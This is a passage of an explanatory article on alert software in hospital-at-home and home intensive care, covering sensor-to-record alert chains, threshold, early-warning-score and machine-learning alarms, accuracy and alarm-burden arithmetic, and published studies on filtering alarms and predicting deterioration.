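# AI monitoring in hospital-at-home and home intensive care: safe alerts, supportive feedback and accountability

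## How acute and intensive care at home is monitored

Hospital-at-home is hospital-level treatment of an acute illness in the patient's home, usually for days. Nurses or paramedics visit, doctors consult in person or by video, and between visits a clinical team receives measurements from sensors or from the patient. Home intensive care is long-term care at home for people who depend on a ventilator (a machine that moves air into the lungs) or a tracheostomy (an opening in the windpipe through which they breathe). A nurse or trained relative stays with them most or all of the time. In both settings, software compares measurements with limits or learned patterns and sends alerts, which are messages that prompt a person to look or act.

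Hospital-at-home began before the software it now uses. *Hospital-at-Home* (Congdon, 2026) describes how the geriatrician Bruce Leff of Johns Hopkins carried a pager and a bulky portable phone in a backpack in 1994. Services now treat a range of illnesses this way. For "virtual wards", the English name for hospital-at-home, NHS England's *A guide to setting up technology-enabled virtual wards* lists respiratory problems, heart failure and flare-ups of frailty-related conditions in adults, and acute respiratory illness, gastroenteritis and neonatal jaundice in children.

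### Who is in the room

The main safety difference between the settings is who is there when something goes wrong. A hospital-at-home patient may live with family, but no clinician stays in the house, and many patients are alone between visits. The American rules, as the American Hospital Association (2020) described them at their launch, require a physician to evaluate the patient in person before home care begins, a registered nurse to evaluate the patient once a day in person or remotely, and nurses or paramedics to visit twice a day. If those visits were at nine in the morning and five in the afternoon, no member of the team would be in the house for the sixteen hours overnight.

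To allow this, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the public insurance for older Americans, had to suspend some of its hospital rules. CMS's *Acute Hospital Care at Home Data Release Fact Sheet* (2026) lists these rules, including one that requires nursing on the premises 24 hours a day and another that requires a registered nurse to be immediately available. On a ward, those rules mean that someone is nearby when a monitor sounds an alarm.

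Wards usually check vital signs (pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature, oxygen saturation) every four to eight hours. Whitehead and Conley (2023), in *The Next Frontier of Remote Patient Monitoring*, cite data in which as few as 5% of inpatients had two checks a day or fewer. Without sensors, a patient at home who gets two visits a day is therefore observed less than almost any inpatient. Whitehead and Conley want sensors to fill this gap. For suitable patients, they would also replace one of the two daily visits with a remote nurse who has sensor data, which would make the programme rely more on its alerts. Conley has relevant experience but also an interest in the proposal, as an adviser to the remote-monitoring company Biofourmis.

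In home intensive care, by contrast, suitable nursing staff are always with the patient. *Bedarfslagen, Bedürfnisse und sektorenübergreifende Versorgungsabläufe außerklinisch beatmeter Intensivpatienten*, a study of out-of-hospital intensive care in Germany by Knizia, Büscher and colleagues, gives their permanent presence as one reason this care costs so much. When the ventilator alarm sounds, the nurse in the room can look at the patient's chest, check the tube and clear it.

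Emergencies also develop at different speeds. Pneumonia or heart failure typically worsens over hours, which leaves time for a phone call and a visit. A ventilator tube that comes loose can kill within minutes, so a remote clinician is little use as the first responder. Home intensive care also lasts much longer. Among the people Knizia and colleagues followed from their entry into care, 38% had died after one year and 51% after two, but 30% remained in care for more than five years. A family that can put up with a nuisance for the length of a pneumonia may not be able to for five years.

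### How many people

CMS launched Acute Hospital Care at Home in the United States as an emergency measure in November 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress has extended it several times, but its legal basis kept expiring until the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026 extended the waivers to 30 September 2030. According to the Senate Finance Committee's summary of the act, the same section sets terms for a new interim study of the programme. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital at home enters expansion cycle* reports that, because of a lapse in early 2026, UMass Memorial Medical Center in Massachusetts stopped taking new hospital-at-home patients on 28 January and moved those still in home care on 30 January back into hospital.

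As of March 2026, 366 programmes in 139 health systems and 37 states had CMS approval (Patel and Li, 2026, *Designing care at home as an integrated continuum*). In September 2025, TechTarget reported 419 approved facilities in 39 states. The number may have fallen, or the two counts may use different definitions of a programme.

Approval is a poor measure of how much a hospital uses home care. *Outcomes Associated With Hospital at Home vs Traditional Inpatient Stay* started from 313 approved hospitals, of which 68 met its criteria. Those 68 admitted 6,537 patients to home care over two years, and 11 of the hospitals accounted for about half of the admissions. The other 57 averaged fewer than 60 admissions each, or roughly one every thirteen days. A team that sees so few patients gets little practice in telling real alerts from false ones.

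England has a larger service for its size. HSJ (2026) reported from official figures that virtual wards held 11,474 patients in January 2026 and had 12,725 "beds", meaning places on a team's list. Occupancy was 90% that month and fell to 84% in February. Capacity had grown by only 98 beds in a year, after dedicated funding ended in March 2024. Provision varies widely by region. HTN's *Deep dive into virtual wards capacity and occupancy* (2025) gives a national average of 19.7 beds per 100,000 people registered with a family doctor in October 2025, and 41.2 in Northamptonshire. NHS England's *Virtual Ward*, which publishes the monthly statistics, advises using them with caution. They count all patients on virtual wards, including those who don't wear a sensor.

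Germany has unusually detailed figures on home intensive care, though they cover only people insured with the AOK, a group of statutory health insurers. Knizia and colleagues counted 6,320 AOK-insured people receiving this care per quarter in 2022, up 11% from 2018. About 71% lived in their own homes, and most of the rest lived in shared flats with nursing care or in residential institutions. Only 21% had invasive ventilation, in which a machine pushes air through a tube in the windpipe. Another 62% had a tracheostomy but no invasive ventilation, and 18% had neither, so the German category includes more than ventilator care. About 35% spent time in hospital in an average quarter of 2022.

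### One reading, from sensor to record

A woman with pneumonia might be on the second night of a hospital-at-home stay when her oxygen saturation falls to 88% at three in the morning. Whether anyone responds depends on a chain of devices and people.

Monitoring begins with a sensor, which Whitehead and Conley class as ambient (such as radar in the room), wearable (such as a chest patch) or intermittent (such as a blood pressure cuff). If she wears a continuous sensor, it registers the fall in her reading. Many patients have no such device. NHS England's minimum is that patients measure agreed vital signs themselves and enter them in an app or on a website, so there is no reading at three in the morning, when she is asleep. Sensor readings can also be wrong or missing, because a cold finger or a loose clip can produce a low number in a patient who is well or no number in a patient who is unwell.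 Whitehead and Conley ask for more research on how accurately these devices measure acutely ill people who move about, as people at home do.

The reading then travels, usually by Bluetooth, to a gateway, which is a phone, a tablet or a small hub near the bed. This link can fail if the gateway's battery is flat or the patient walks out of range. The gateway then sends the reading over the home broadband or a mobile network, and *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Home-Care and Community Nursing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that connections differ considerably from one community to the next. A break at either link is dangerous because the clinician's screen may still show 96% from midnight, and unless the software marks the reading as old, a patient whose data have stopped looks the same as a patient who is stable. A designer can have the software send an alert whenever data stop,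 but it will then also send one every time the patient goes out of range to use the bathroom.

Next, software compares the reading with the limits the team has set for this patient. If those limits are wrong, the alerts can be wrong even when the reading is accurate. For example, some people with chronic lung disease live with an oxygen saturation of around 90%. If nobody lowers a default limit of 92% for them, the software will send alerts all night.

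The alert then has to reach someone, and may appear as a coloured row on a dashboard, a text message or a call. In 2023 Whitehead and Conley still listed two basic tasks as work to be done: setting up an alert pathway that reaches the right clinician, and building software that notifies the team without fail. In hospital-at-home, the first person to respond is typically a nurse at a remote desk with a list of patients. The nurse cannot look at the patient's face or reseat the clip on their finger, so the nurse telephones. An unanswered call does not show whether the patient is asleep or unconscious.

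Escalation means the agreed steps from an alert to a call, a visit or a transfer to hospital. The final action may range from repeating a measurement to sending an ambulance. NHS England expects every virtual ward to include escalation plans in its operating procedures and to train staff in them, and Patel and Li list a guaranteed rapid emergency response among the American conditions. A written plan can still fail on a night when the visiting team is an hour away. NewYork-Presbyterian, a New York hospital system, ran full-scale simulations to test its workflows before opening its programme in November 2025, according to *NewYork-Presbyterian sees early hospital-at-home gains* in Becker's Hospital Review.

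Finally, the reading, the alert and the response should all enter the patient's health record, so that the morning nurse knows what happened overnight. If the monitoring platform does not connect to that record, somebody has to copy the data across, or the nurse will not see them. National data collections are less detailed. CMS gathers the number of patients admitted to home care, the number transferred back to hospital ("patient escalations") and the number of unanticipated deaths. NHS England's *Virtual Wards* (2026), a new patient-level data standard, covers service provision, capacity, use and patient flow. The descriptions of these two collections do not mention alerts. A researcher can use the CMS counts to see how many patients went back to hospital, but not whether an alert came first or how many alerts led to nothing.

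In home intensive care the chain is much shorter. Sensors inside the ventilator measure pressure and flow, a loudspeaker sounds an alarm, and a person in the room responds. This doesn't need a gateway or network. The main risk is that nobody hears or responds to the alarm, because a door is closed, a relative is asleep after several bad nights, or a nurse has already heard the same sound twenty times that evening. Some homes add a remote link so a clinic can follow the ventilator's data. That link has the same gateway and network problems as any other, but the local alarm does not depend on it.

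### Four kinds of alert software

A threshold alarm fires when one vital sign crosses a fixed limit. The English virtual ward platforms work this way when they notify clinicians that a patient has moved "outside agreed parameters", in the words of NHS England's guide. Anyone can understand why a threshold alarm fired, but a weakness of these alarms is that they treat each vital sign separately.

An early warning score combines several vital signs into one number. The best known, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) of the Royal College of Physicians in London, gives each vital sign points according to how far it is from normal. For example, a patient who is alert and breathing room air might have a breathing rate of 22 (2 points), oxygen saturation of 94% (1), pulse of 95 (1), temperature of 38.3 °C (1) and systolic blood pressure of 108 (1). None of these readings would trigger a threshold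 alarm with ordinary limits, but they add up to 6, and the threshold for urgent review by a clinician is 5. NEWS was designed for hospitals, where a nurse at the bedside can judge whether the patient is confused, and a wearable sensor does not provide that part of the score.

A machine-learning alarm comes from a model that has learned patterns from past patients' data. A developer might train one on thousands of earlier home stays, each labelled by whether the patient went back to hospital. The model could then use a patient's readings from the last day to estimate the probability of transfer within the next day. Such a model can pick up combinations and trends that nobody wrote into a scoring chart, which also makes it harder for a nurse to check. Wang and colleagues searched for studies of AI in home and community nursing up to May 2026 and found only 16 that qualified, some of which involved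 models built on nurses' notes. Most were early-stage studies that developed or validated a tool rather than using it in routine care.

Congdon includes large language models among the technologies that now make hospital-at-home more feasible. A language-model assistant, which works with text, could plausibly draft a summary for the morning team from the night's readings, the nurse's notes and the patient's messages. It could also answer a patient who asks in a chat window whether a reading of 88% is dangerous. It can fail in ways that a threshold cannot, such as leaving the one important reading out of a fluent summary or reassuring somebody who should call for help.

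### What the accuracy figures mean

Most claims about alert software rest on a few measures, which are easiest to see in a small example with invented numbers. Suppose a hospital-at-home service has 100 patients, 10 of whom will deteriorate in the next day. Software gives each patient one risk score, and the scores fall into three bands.

| Risk score | Patients who deteriorate | Patients who stay stable | All patients |
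|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Medium | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| Low | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If the service sends an alert for every high or medium score, it sends 26 alerts. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real events that the system flags, here 8 of 10 (80%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that correspond to real events, here 8 of 26 (31%). Alert burden is the number of alerts per patient per hour or day, here 0.26 per patient per day.

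The service could instead keep the same software and raise the cut-off so that only high scores trigger alerts. It would then send 10 alerts, five of them for patients who deteriorate, so the positive predictive value would rise to 50%. Sensitivity would drop to 50%, because the other five of the ten patients who deteriorate would trigger no alert.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises performance over all possible cut-offs. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the share of stable patients who trigger a false alert, with one point for each cut-off. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who will deteriorate has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who will stay stable, with ties counting as half. The table contains 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. The deteriorating patient has the higher score in 745 of them, counting ties as half, so the AUC is 745/900, or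 0.83. Chance performance corresponds to an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking to 1.

An AUC of 0.83 does not account for how common deterioration is or how often the software runs, and both matter a great deal at home. If the same software, with the same cut-off, were used in a service where 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate instead of 10 in 100, it would still catch 8 of the 10. But it would also flag a fifth of the 990 stable patients, or 198 people, so the positive predictive value would fall from 31% to about 4% while the AUC stayed the same. A model that scores each patient once a day can send at most one alert per patient per day, while a continuous monitor has thousands of chances to send one, so even a tiny error rate per reading can cause false alerts throughout the night. Sensitivity and AUC are therefore hard to interpret without the alert burden.

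### Two errors

Every alert system can miss a deterioration or send a needless alert. For any given software, moving the cut-off to make one error less common makes the other more common.

The right cut-off for sending an alert depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Sending an alert is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *N*, where *p* is the probability that the patient is deteriorating, *M* is the harm from missing it and *N* is the harm from a needless alert. This is equivalent to *p* being greater than *N*/(*N* + *M*). If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a needless alert, the service should send an alert whenever the probability exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If a needless alert becomes twice as harmful and nothing else changes, the cut-off rises to about 9%.

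Help is further away at home than on a ward, so a missed deterioration probably does more harm there too, at least for a patient who is alone. If missed deteriorations and needless alerts both do twice as much harm, the best cut-off for sending an alert does not change. The greater harm from needless alerts at home is therefore a weak argument for sending fewer of them from the same software. It is a much stronger argument for better sensors and models, which can reduce both kinds of error at the same time.

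On a ward, a nurse can usually resolve a needless alert with a short walk to the bed, for example to replace a clip that has slipped, and can sleep away from the alarms after the shift. In hospital-at-home, the remote nurse has to check by telephone, which at night means waking a sick person and perhaps frightening them. An unanswered call may bring a crew to the door. In home intensive care, the alarm sounds in the family's living space, and a relative who gets up for it cannot hand over to another shift and will be listening again the next night. One needless alarm a night adds up to five over a five-day hospital-at-home stay, and to more than 1,800 over five years on a ventilator.

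## Alarm records from patients' homes

Monitoring systems usually store the readings they receive, so researchers can run them through different alert rules and count how often each would have fired, without putting any patient at risk. They can also check the health record to see what happened to the patient afterwards. Two studies published in 2026 did this with readings from adults at home. A Copenhagen group tested a filter for threshold alarms, and a Boston group compared threshold alarms with an early warning score and a machine-learning alarm.

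### Filtering by severity and duration

In *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home*, Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026) used 8,372 hours of data from 98 adults who had gone home from a Copenhagen hospital after an acute illness. About half had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. All had met the ordinary criteria for discharge, so they were probably less ill than hospital-at-home patients. The participants wore up to three devices: a chest patch for heart rate and breathing rate, a pulse oximeter on the wrist for oxygen saturation, and a cuff that measured blood pressure once an hour.

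The researchers processed the data in three ways. Without filtering, an alert fired whenever a vital sign stayed past its limit for more than a minute. With artefact removal, the software first discarded readings caused by a signal problem, such as a loose electrode. With artefact removal and clinical filtering, a deviation also had to last for a set time before it triggered an alert, and this time was shorter for more severe deviations.

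| Vital sign | Reading | Time before an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 92% or below | 60 minutes |
| | 88% or below | 10 minutes |
| | 85% or below | 5 minutes |
| | 80% or below | 1 minute |
| Breaths per minute | 24 or more | 5 minutes |
| | 5 or fewer | 1 minute |
| Heartbeats per minute | 111 or more | 60 minutes |
| | above 130 | 30 minutes |
| | 30 to 40 | 5 minutes |
| | below 30 | 1 minute |
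| Systolic blood pressure | below 90 | 30 minutes |
| | below 70 | one measurement |
| | 180 or more | 60 minutes |
| | 220 or more | one measurement |

If a patient's saturation fell to 88% and stayed there, these rules would produce an alert after ten minutes. If it fell to 89% and stayed there, the alert would come after an hour. The idea is that a mild deviation does harm only if it lasts, while a severe one needs attention at once.

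Without filtering, the median number of alerts was 74 per patient per day. Removing artefacts reduced it to 67, and adding the clinical filter, which ignores mild or brief deviations, reduced it to 5. Average daily alerts fell most for saturation of 92% or below (from 24 to 1), fast breathing (17 to 2.1) and a heart rate of 111 or more (9.1 to 0.1). Alerts for saturation of 80% or below didn't fall, because the filter lets them through after one minute.

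Sigvardt and colleagues report an 84% reduction in alerts, although the median fell by 93%, from 74 to 5. The 84% is probably based on averages, which a few patients with very many alerts pull upwards. The average rates for the separate kinds of alert add up to about 68.7 per patient per day without filtering and 8.8 with the full filter, a fall of 87%. A service needs the average to plan staffing, because it determines the total number of alerts. Even with the full filter, a service with 30 such patients would get about 264 alerts a day, or one every five and a half minutes.

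Both versions with artefact removal repeated an alert every ten minutes for as long as the deviation lasted. The description of the unfiltered version mentions no such interval, so a saturation that hovered around 92% could perhaps set off one alert after another, while an hour spent steadily at 85% might count only once. This could explain why the median number of alerts for saturation of 88% or below unexpectedly rose from 2 to 4 after artefact removal. Sigvardt and colleagues suggest better signal quality as a possible reason. The fall from 67 to 5 is the fairer measure of the clinical filter, because both versions compared repeated alerts in the same way, and it is nearly as large as the fall from the unfiltered version.

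Two other data processing choices affect how the rules work in practice. The researchers took the highest oxygen reading in each five-minute window to reduce the effect of movement. If they did this before applying the rules, a one-minute dip to 78% would not show up in the data. They also filled in missing blood pressure values by carrying the last reading forward for up to an hour, so a single reading of 85 could satisfy a rule that requires 30 minutes below 90.

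### Alerts before serious events

A filter is an improvement only if it keeps the important alerts. Three of the 98 patients had a serious adverse event during monitoring or within a day after it ended. In the 24 hours before these events, the unfiltered rules produced 17, 22 and 34 alerts. The full filter left 0, 3 and 8, so it would have removed every alert for one of the three patients.

Across the three patients, the filter cut the alerts from 73 to 11 (85%). That is about the same as the cut across all patients, whereas a filter that could tell dangerous deviations from harmless ones should remove a much smaller share before a serious event. Even without the filter, all three patients had fewer alerts than the median of 74 a day and the lower quartile of 36, though a patient whose event came after monitoring had ended would have had less than a full day of data. Three events are far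 too few to judge diagnostic performance, and Sigvardt and colleagues draw no conclusion about it.

A larger study from the same research group gives further grounds for doubt. Aagaard, Olsen and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic Value of Traditional and Optimised Vital Sign Thresholds*, examined continuous recordings from hospital wards, with 1,077 patients in the analysis of heart and breathing rate and 761 in that of oxygen saturation. They tested whether the time each patient spent beyond limits taken from NEWS predicted a serious adverse event within 30 days. The AUC was between 0.47 and 0.50, no better than chance. Patients who had an event spent an average of 370 minutes with a saturation below 92% in their last 24 hours of recording before it, compared with 376 minutes for patients who had none. The paper also cites an earlier study of patients after major abdominal surgery, in which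 four oxygen rules, practically the same as those in the home filter, had no significant association with later events.

This was a hard test for the limits because 283 of the 326 patients with an event in the heart-rate analysis had it after monitoring had stopped, and a fast pulse can't be expected to predict an infection three weeks later. But even for the 43 patients whose event came during monitoring, the best rule Aagaard and colleagues found (a heart rate above 91 for at least 56 minutes) had an AUC of only 0.65. Some rules did better for particular kinds of event. For example, a heart rate above 104 for 36 minutes had an AUC of 0.82 for respiratory events during monitoring. However, that figure is based on eight events, and the researchers evaluated 6,456 thresholds for specific kinds of event, so some were bound to look good by chance.

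The clinical filter clearly makes home monitoring quieter. Nobody has yet shown that the alerts it keeps are the right ones.

### Threshold, score and machine-learning alarms compared

The Boston study, *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026), covers 526 acutely ill hospital-at-home patients with a median age of 71. Clinical teams chose the limits for the threshold alarms, which responded to heart rate, breathing rate and falls. The score alarm used NEWS. The machine-learning alarm used an unsupervised algorithm, which detects unusual patterns in heart rate, breathing rate and activity without training on examples labelled as deterioration.

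The researchers went back through the health records and judged the alarms in two ways. An alarm had clinical utility if it was associated with a change in the patient's care. They also used a safety composite, a single outcome that counts any of several safety events. The last two rows of the table apply the results to a service with 30 patients over one day.

| | Threshold | NEWS | Machine learning |
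|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per patient-hour | 0.132 | 0.005 | 0.032 |
| Positive predictive value (clinical utility) | 0.073 | 0.247 | 0.181 |
| AUC (safety composite) | 0.557 | 0.578 | 0.656 |
| Alarms a day, 30 patients | 95 | 4 | 23 |
| Useful alarms a day, 30 patients | 7 | 1 | 4 |

Thirty patients monitored for 24 hours make 720 patient-hours. At 0.132 threshold alarms per patient-hour, that is about 95 alarms, of which about 7 would be useful, given the positive predictive value of 0.073. The nurse at the remote desk would get a threshold alarm every 15 minutes, a machine-learning alarm about once an hour, or a NEWS alarm about every seven hours.

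NEWS had the highest positive predictive value, with a quarter of its alarms being useful, but it raised so few alarms that the service would get about one useful alarm a day instead of seven. The machine-learning alarm also reduced the total number of alarms and lost some useful ones, though far fewer than NEWS did.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Moving from thresholds to machine learning would avoid about 69 needless alarms a day but lose 2.8 useful ones, or about 25 needless alarms avoided for each useful alarm lost. Moving from machine learning to NEWS would avoid only about five for each useful alarm lost. On these figures, NEWS is best if losing a useful alarm does less than five times the harm of a needless one, thresholds are best if it does more than 25 times the harm, and machine learning is best in between.

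This arithmetic treats each alarm as a separate event, but a patient whose heart failure worsens overnight may set off the heart-rate alarm several times and the breathing-rate alarm as well. Seven useful threshold alarms could therefore come from seven deteriorating patients or from just one. If they all came from one patient, a single NEWS alarm might have been enough, and the service would have lost nothing by switching. A service choosing between these systems therefore needs to know what share of deteriorating patients had at least one alarm, and how early it came.

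The AUCs are low for all three. Given one case with a safety event and one without, the machine-learning alarm would rank them correctly about two times in three, and the threshold alarm only slightly more often than chance. NEWS had the highest positive predictive value but a lower AUC than machine learning. This can happen because the two measures concern different outcomes, and because an alarm that seldom fires can be right fairly often when it does while missing most events. With a single fixed cut-off, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of stable cases in which the alarm stays silent). For example, a hypothetical alarm that stayed silent in 98% of stable cases but caught only 18% of events would have an AUC of 0.58.

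English data also suggest that NEWS loses some of its value at home. *Clinical acuity and National Early Warning Scores (NEWS2) of remotely monitored patients* covered 2,533 people on virtual wards and found that NEWS2, the current version of the score, was a poor predictor of who would go into hospital. Two-thirds had a score of 2 or less on admission to the virtual ward, and only 7% later went into hospital, which lowers the positive predictive value of any alert system.

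The measure of usefulness could favour threshold alarms. If the clinical team saw these alarms at the time, an alarm could prompt a call and a change of treatment, and so be counted as useful, whereas alarms that researchers calculated only afterwards could not affect treatment. Thresholds still had the lowest positive predictive value, so the true gap may be wider than the figures suggest.

However, the study was funded by Biofourmis, a remote-monitoring company with a commercial interest in the results. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2021), the machine-learning alarm was the BioVitals Index. Biofourmis (2020) announced that it had developed its BioVitals home-hospital platform with Brigham and Women's Hospital, where the study took place. The registry entry also describes separate groups of patients for training and testing the algorithm, with a total of 526, the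 same number as in the published study. The results may therefore include patients whose data trained the algorithm, which would make it appear to perform better than it would on new patients. The figures may still be correct, but a comparison at another hospital, without the company's funding, would be much stronger evidence.

### The same patients, 65 alarms or 3,113

The Boston threshold alarms fired about three times per patient per day, while the unfiltered Copenhagen alerts fired a median of 74 times. The two rates are not directly comparable because the Boston alarms excluded oxygen saturation, clinicians there chose the limits, and the patients were different, but alarm settings alone can produce differences of this size.

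Zahradka, Geoghan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Remote Vital Sign Monitoring and Alarms*, showed this with data from 76 hospital-at-home patients. All six worked for Current Health, which makes the arm-worn sensor used in the study. They divided the patients' stays into 3,270 four-hour windows and counted those with at least one alarm, which partly corrects for repeated alarms. They then varied the alarm rules, how often the software took a reading, and the period over which it averaged readings. Depending on these settings, between 65 (2%) and 3,113 (95%) of the windows had an alarm.

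Small changes to a limit greatly affected the number of alarms. An oxygen limit of 92% instead of 91% raised the number of alarm windows by a third. A breathing-rate limit of 20 instead of 25 more than doubled it, because the median patient breathed about 19 times a minute and many ordinary readings lie just above 20. Rules that required two abnormal vital signs at once produced far fewer alarms. For one patient with a typical saturation of about 93%, a rule for low oxygen alone, using one-hour averages, would have fired two or three times a day. Also requiring fast breathing would have reduced this to about once in five days.

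Averaging can delay alarms. The software used a rolling median, the middle value of all readings in the period. If a patient's saturation falls suddenly and stays low, a four-hour median crosses the limit only when more than half of its readings are low, about two hours later. Zahradka and colleagues reported earlier detection with longer averaging periods, but they attribute this partly to a carry-over effect, in which an abnormal median from one window was still abnormal when the next began, so the alarm counted as early. Their data did not record which patients deteriorated, so they could not determine which setting was safest.

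A low alarm count can also mean that data were missing. One patient in the same study had a median saturation of 79%, yet the oxygen rules with one-hour averaging never fired. The patient wore the sensor only a fifth of the time, and probably wore it wrongly. Greer, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Vital Sign Monitoring in Acutely Unwell Hospital at Home Patients*, measured such gaps among 26 patients in Oxford. The chest patch, which required no effort from the patient, supplied at least one heart rate in 89% of four-hour windows. Patients had to put on the oximeter themselves, and only 58% of twelve-hour daytime windows had any oxygen reading. In the other 42%, an oxygen alarm could not have fired however ill the patient was. Any published alarm rate should include how much of the time the sensor was working.

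### Limits and delays that adapt

Duration rules do not help a patient whose normal saturation is 90%. The deviation lasts all night, so it passes the 60-minute test and the alert repeats every ten minutes. Patient-specific thresholds are meant to solve this by setting the limits around what is normal for that person. A clinician can choose the limits, or software can calculate them from the patient's own readings.

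van Rossum, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring*, tested the automatic version on stored data from 39 surgical patients in an Amsterdam hospital, who had 18 adverse events between them. The software used each patient's first 24 hours to find the range that held the middle 98% of readings, and took the ends of that range as the new limits. The share of events with an alarm before diagnosis rose from 39% to 56%. The alarm rate rose from 0.49 to 1.8 per patient per day, and 83% of the alarms were false, up from 59%. Sigvardt and colleagues cite this work as evidence that adaptive thresholds can reduce false alerts while keeping sensitivity, but for individual thresholds it found the opposite of a reduction.

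This is partly because 2% of a patient's readings will fall outside limits drawn this way even if the readings stay as they were on the first day. The sensor took a reading every two minutes, or 720 a day, so about 14 readings a day for each vital sign would be out of range in a patient who had not changed. Most would be isolated and cause no alarm, because the system required seven in a row, but a walk down the corridor can easily produce such a run.

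A personal baseline is also dangerous if the software learns it while the patient is ill. A patient who comes home with pneumonia and breathes 26 times a minute on the first day would get limits that treat 26 as normal. If the software keeps updating the baseline, the limits can shift as the patient slowly declines. Limits that clinicians adjust by hand avoid some of this, but Sigvardt and colleagues warn that caregivers' biases may influence them and that they need constant recalibration. The next nurse on duty also has to know that somebody changed the limits, and why.

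Adaptive delays change how long the software waits before alerting, without changing the alarm limits. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* describes a hospital monitor whose delay depends on how far and for how long a reading has been past the limit. The Copenhagen rules are a simple version of this, with a few fixed steps. Sigvardt and colleagues also cite a study in which adaptive delays cut clinically irrelevant alerts by 73%.

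Reducing alarms risks a late alert or none. When van Rossum and colleagues lengthened a fixed delay from 14 to 24 minutes, the alarm rate halved, but the number of events with an early alarm fell from seven of 18 (39%) to six (33%). They got their best result by combining a longer delay with higher upper limits in the daytime and in the first days after surgery. This gave early alarms for 61% of events, with 0.59 alarms per patient per day, even though each change had reduced early detection when they tried it alone. The combination needs a new trial before anyone relies on it, because the study had 18 events and the researchers chose and tested the settings on the same patients.

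When a relative responds to the alarm, the delays are in seconds. *Alarm Burden in Infants With Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia* (Herrick, Passarella and colleagues, 2022) used home oximeter readings from 20 infants with a chronic lung disease of premature birth. None needed a ventilator at home, but their parents, like families in home intensive care, slept near an alarm for weeks. With the hospital's usual settings (an oxygen saturation limit of 90% and no delay), the median was 23 alarms per eight hours, or about one every 21 minutes. With a limit of 80% and a 15-second delay, the median was below one per eight hours.

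Herrick and colleagues defend the looser settings by citing research that links prolonged falls below 80%, but not necessarily brief ones, to poor development. That argument is about long-term harm to preterm infants and does not apply to a blocked or disconnected breathing tube, where 15 seconds may matter a great deal. No infant in the study needed emergency help while on the monitor, so the record shows how much the looser settings could reduce alarms at night, but not whether the alarm would sound in time in an emergency.

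### Response and benefit

Alarm logs usually record when an alarm fired, but not what staff did about it. They may also record when someone acknowledged the alarm, but a tired nurse can do that without phoning anyone. In many of these studies, researchers generated the alarms afterwards from stored readings, so nobody received them. Counts of such alarms can suggest a risk of alert fatigue, but they can't show whether staff became slower to respond.

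Researchers can learn more by linking alerts to what staff did. Van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues (2025), in *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization*, did this for 174 outpatients in Rotterdam who measured their own blood pressure at home. These patients were much less ill than hospital-at-home patients, and nurses reviewed their alerts only in office hours. Over a year the programme generated 17,293 alerts. Software dealt with 13,647, mostly reminders about missed measurements, and nurses handled the other 3,646.

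The researchers grouped the nurses' alerts by patient and day into 2,101 cases. In 77% of these, the nurse only closed and recorded the alerts. In 23%, the nurse called or wrote to the patient, and treatment changed in only 7%. About 15% of the patients caused more than half of the nurses' alerts, so a service might save more work by reviewing the alert limits for a few patients than by changing them for everyone.

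van Steenkiste and colleagues estimated that raising the limits by 10 mmHg for systolic and 5 mmHg for diastolic pressure would have halved the simple threshold alerts. To estimate the effect on workload, they assumed that an alert which a nurse merely closed had no clinical value. That is plausible for most such alerts, but a nurse can also close an alert that deserved a call, and the log would look exactly the same.

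It is even harder to tell from these records whether an alarm benefited the patient. The Boston researchers counted an alarm as useful if the patient's care changed, but a nurse due at nine in the morning might have made the same change then, or the patient might have recovered just as well without the change. An alarm that did not change care may still have helped, if a midnight phone call reassured a frightened patient. To measure the benefit, researchers have to compare patients whose alarms reach a clinician with similar patients whose alarms do not.

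## Models that predict deterioration, tested on past data

A threshold alarm goes off when a reading is already abnormal. A prediction model is meant to warn days earlier, when changing treatment at home might still prevent a hospital admission. Researchers build these models from stored readings and usually test them on stored readings too, so the results depend heavily on which readings they select.

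### Building a model from home ventilator data

*Prediction of Respiratory Decompensation in Patients Receiving Home Mechanical Ventilation* (Berbel Casado, López Seguí and colleagues, 2025) used data from 482 patients at a hospital in Badalona, Catalonia. All used a ventilator at home without a tube in the windpipe, and more than half had COPD, so most were probably less dependent than people in home intensive care. Their ventilators sent reports on hours of use, mask leak, interrupted breathing, pressure settings and compliance (how consistently the patient used the machine).

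The researchers chose to predict decompensation, which they defined as an emergency visit or hospital admission because the patient's respiratory disease had suddenly worsened. Such events are easy to find in hospital records, but the definition leaves out patients who got worse and recovered at home on antibiotics. The weeks before such an episode could be counted in the data as a stable period.

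The researchers then used five weekly reports, from 35 days to 7 days before each event. Stopping a week early should give a clinic time to act. However, the paper also describes the last report as covering the week just before the event. If so, the model used data that would not be available a week ahead, and its real warning time is shorter.

The model also needs comparison windows in which no decompensation was approaching. If these came only from patients who never went to hospital, the model could score well by identifying frail people, who tend to use their ventilators more, without learning when they deteriorate. Berbel Casado and colleagues therefore also took windows from patients who did have an event, at least 35 days away from it. This only reduces the problem, because other comparison windows came from patients who had no events.

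The researchers balanced the two kinds of window to roughly equal numbers, which left 157 windows in total. They trained eight types of model on these, including logistic regression, which gives each measurement a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability, and a random forest, which combined the predictions of 200 decision trees.

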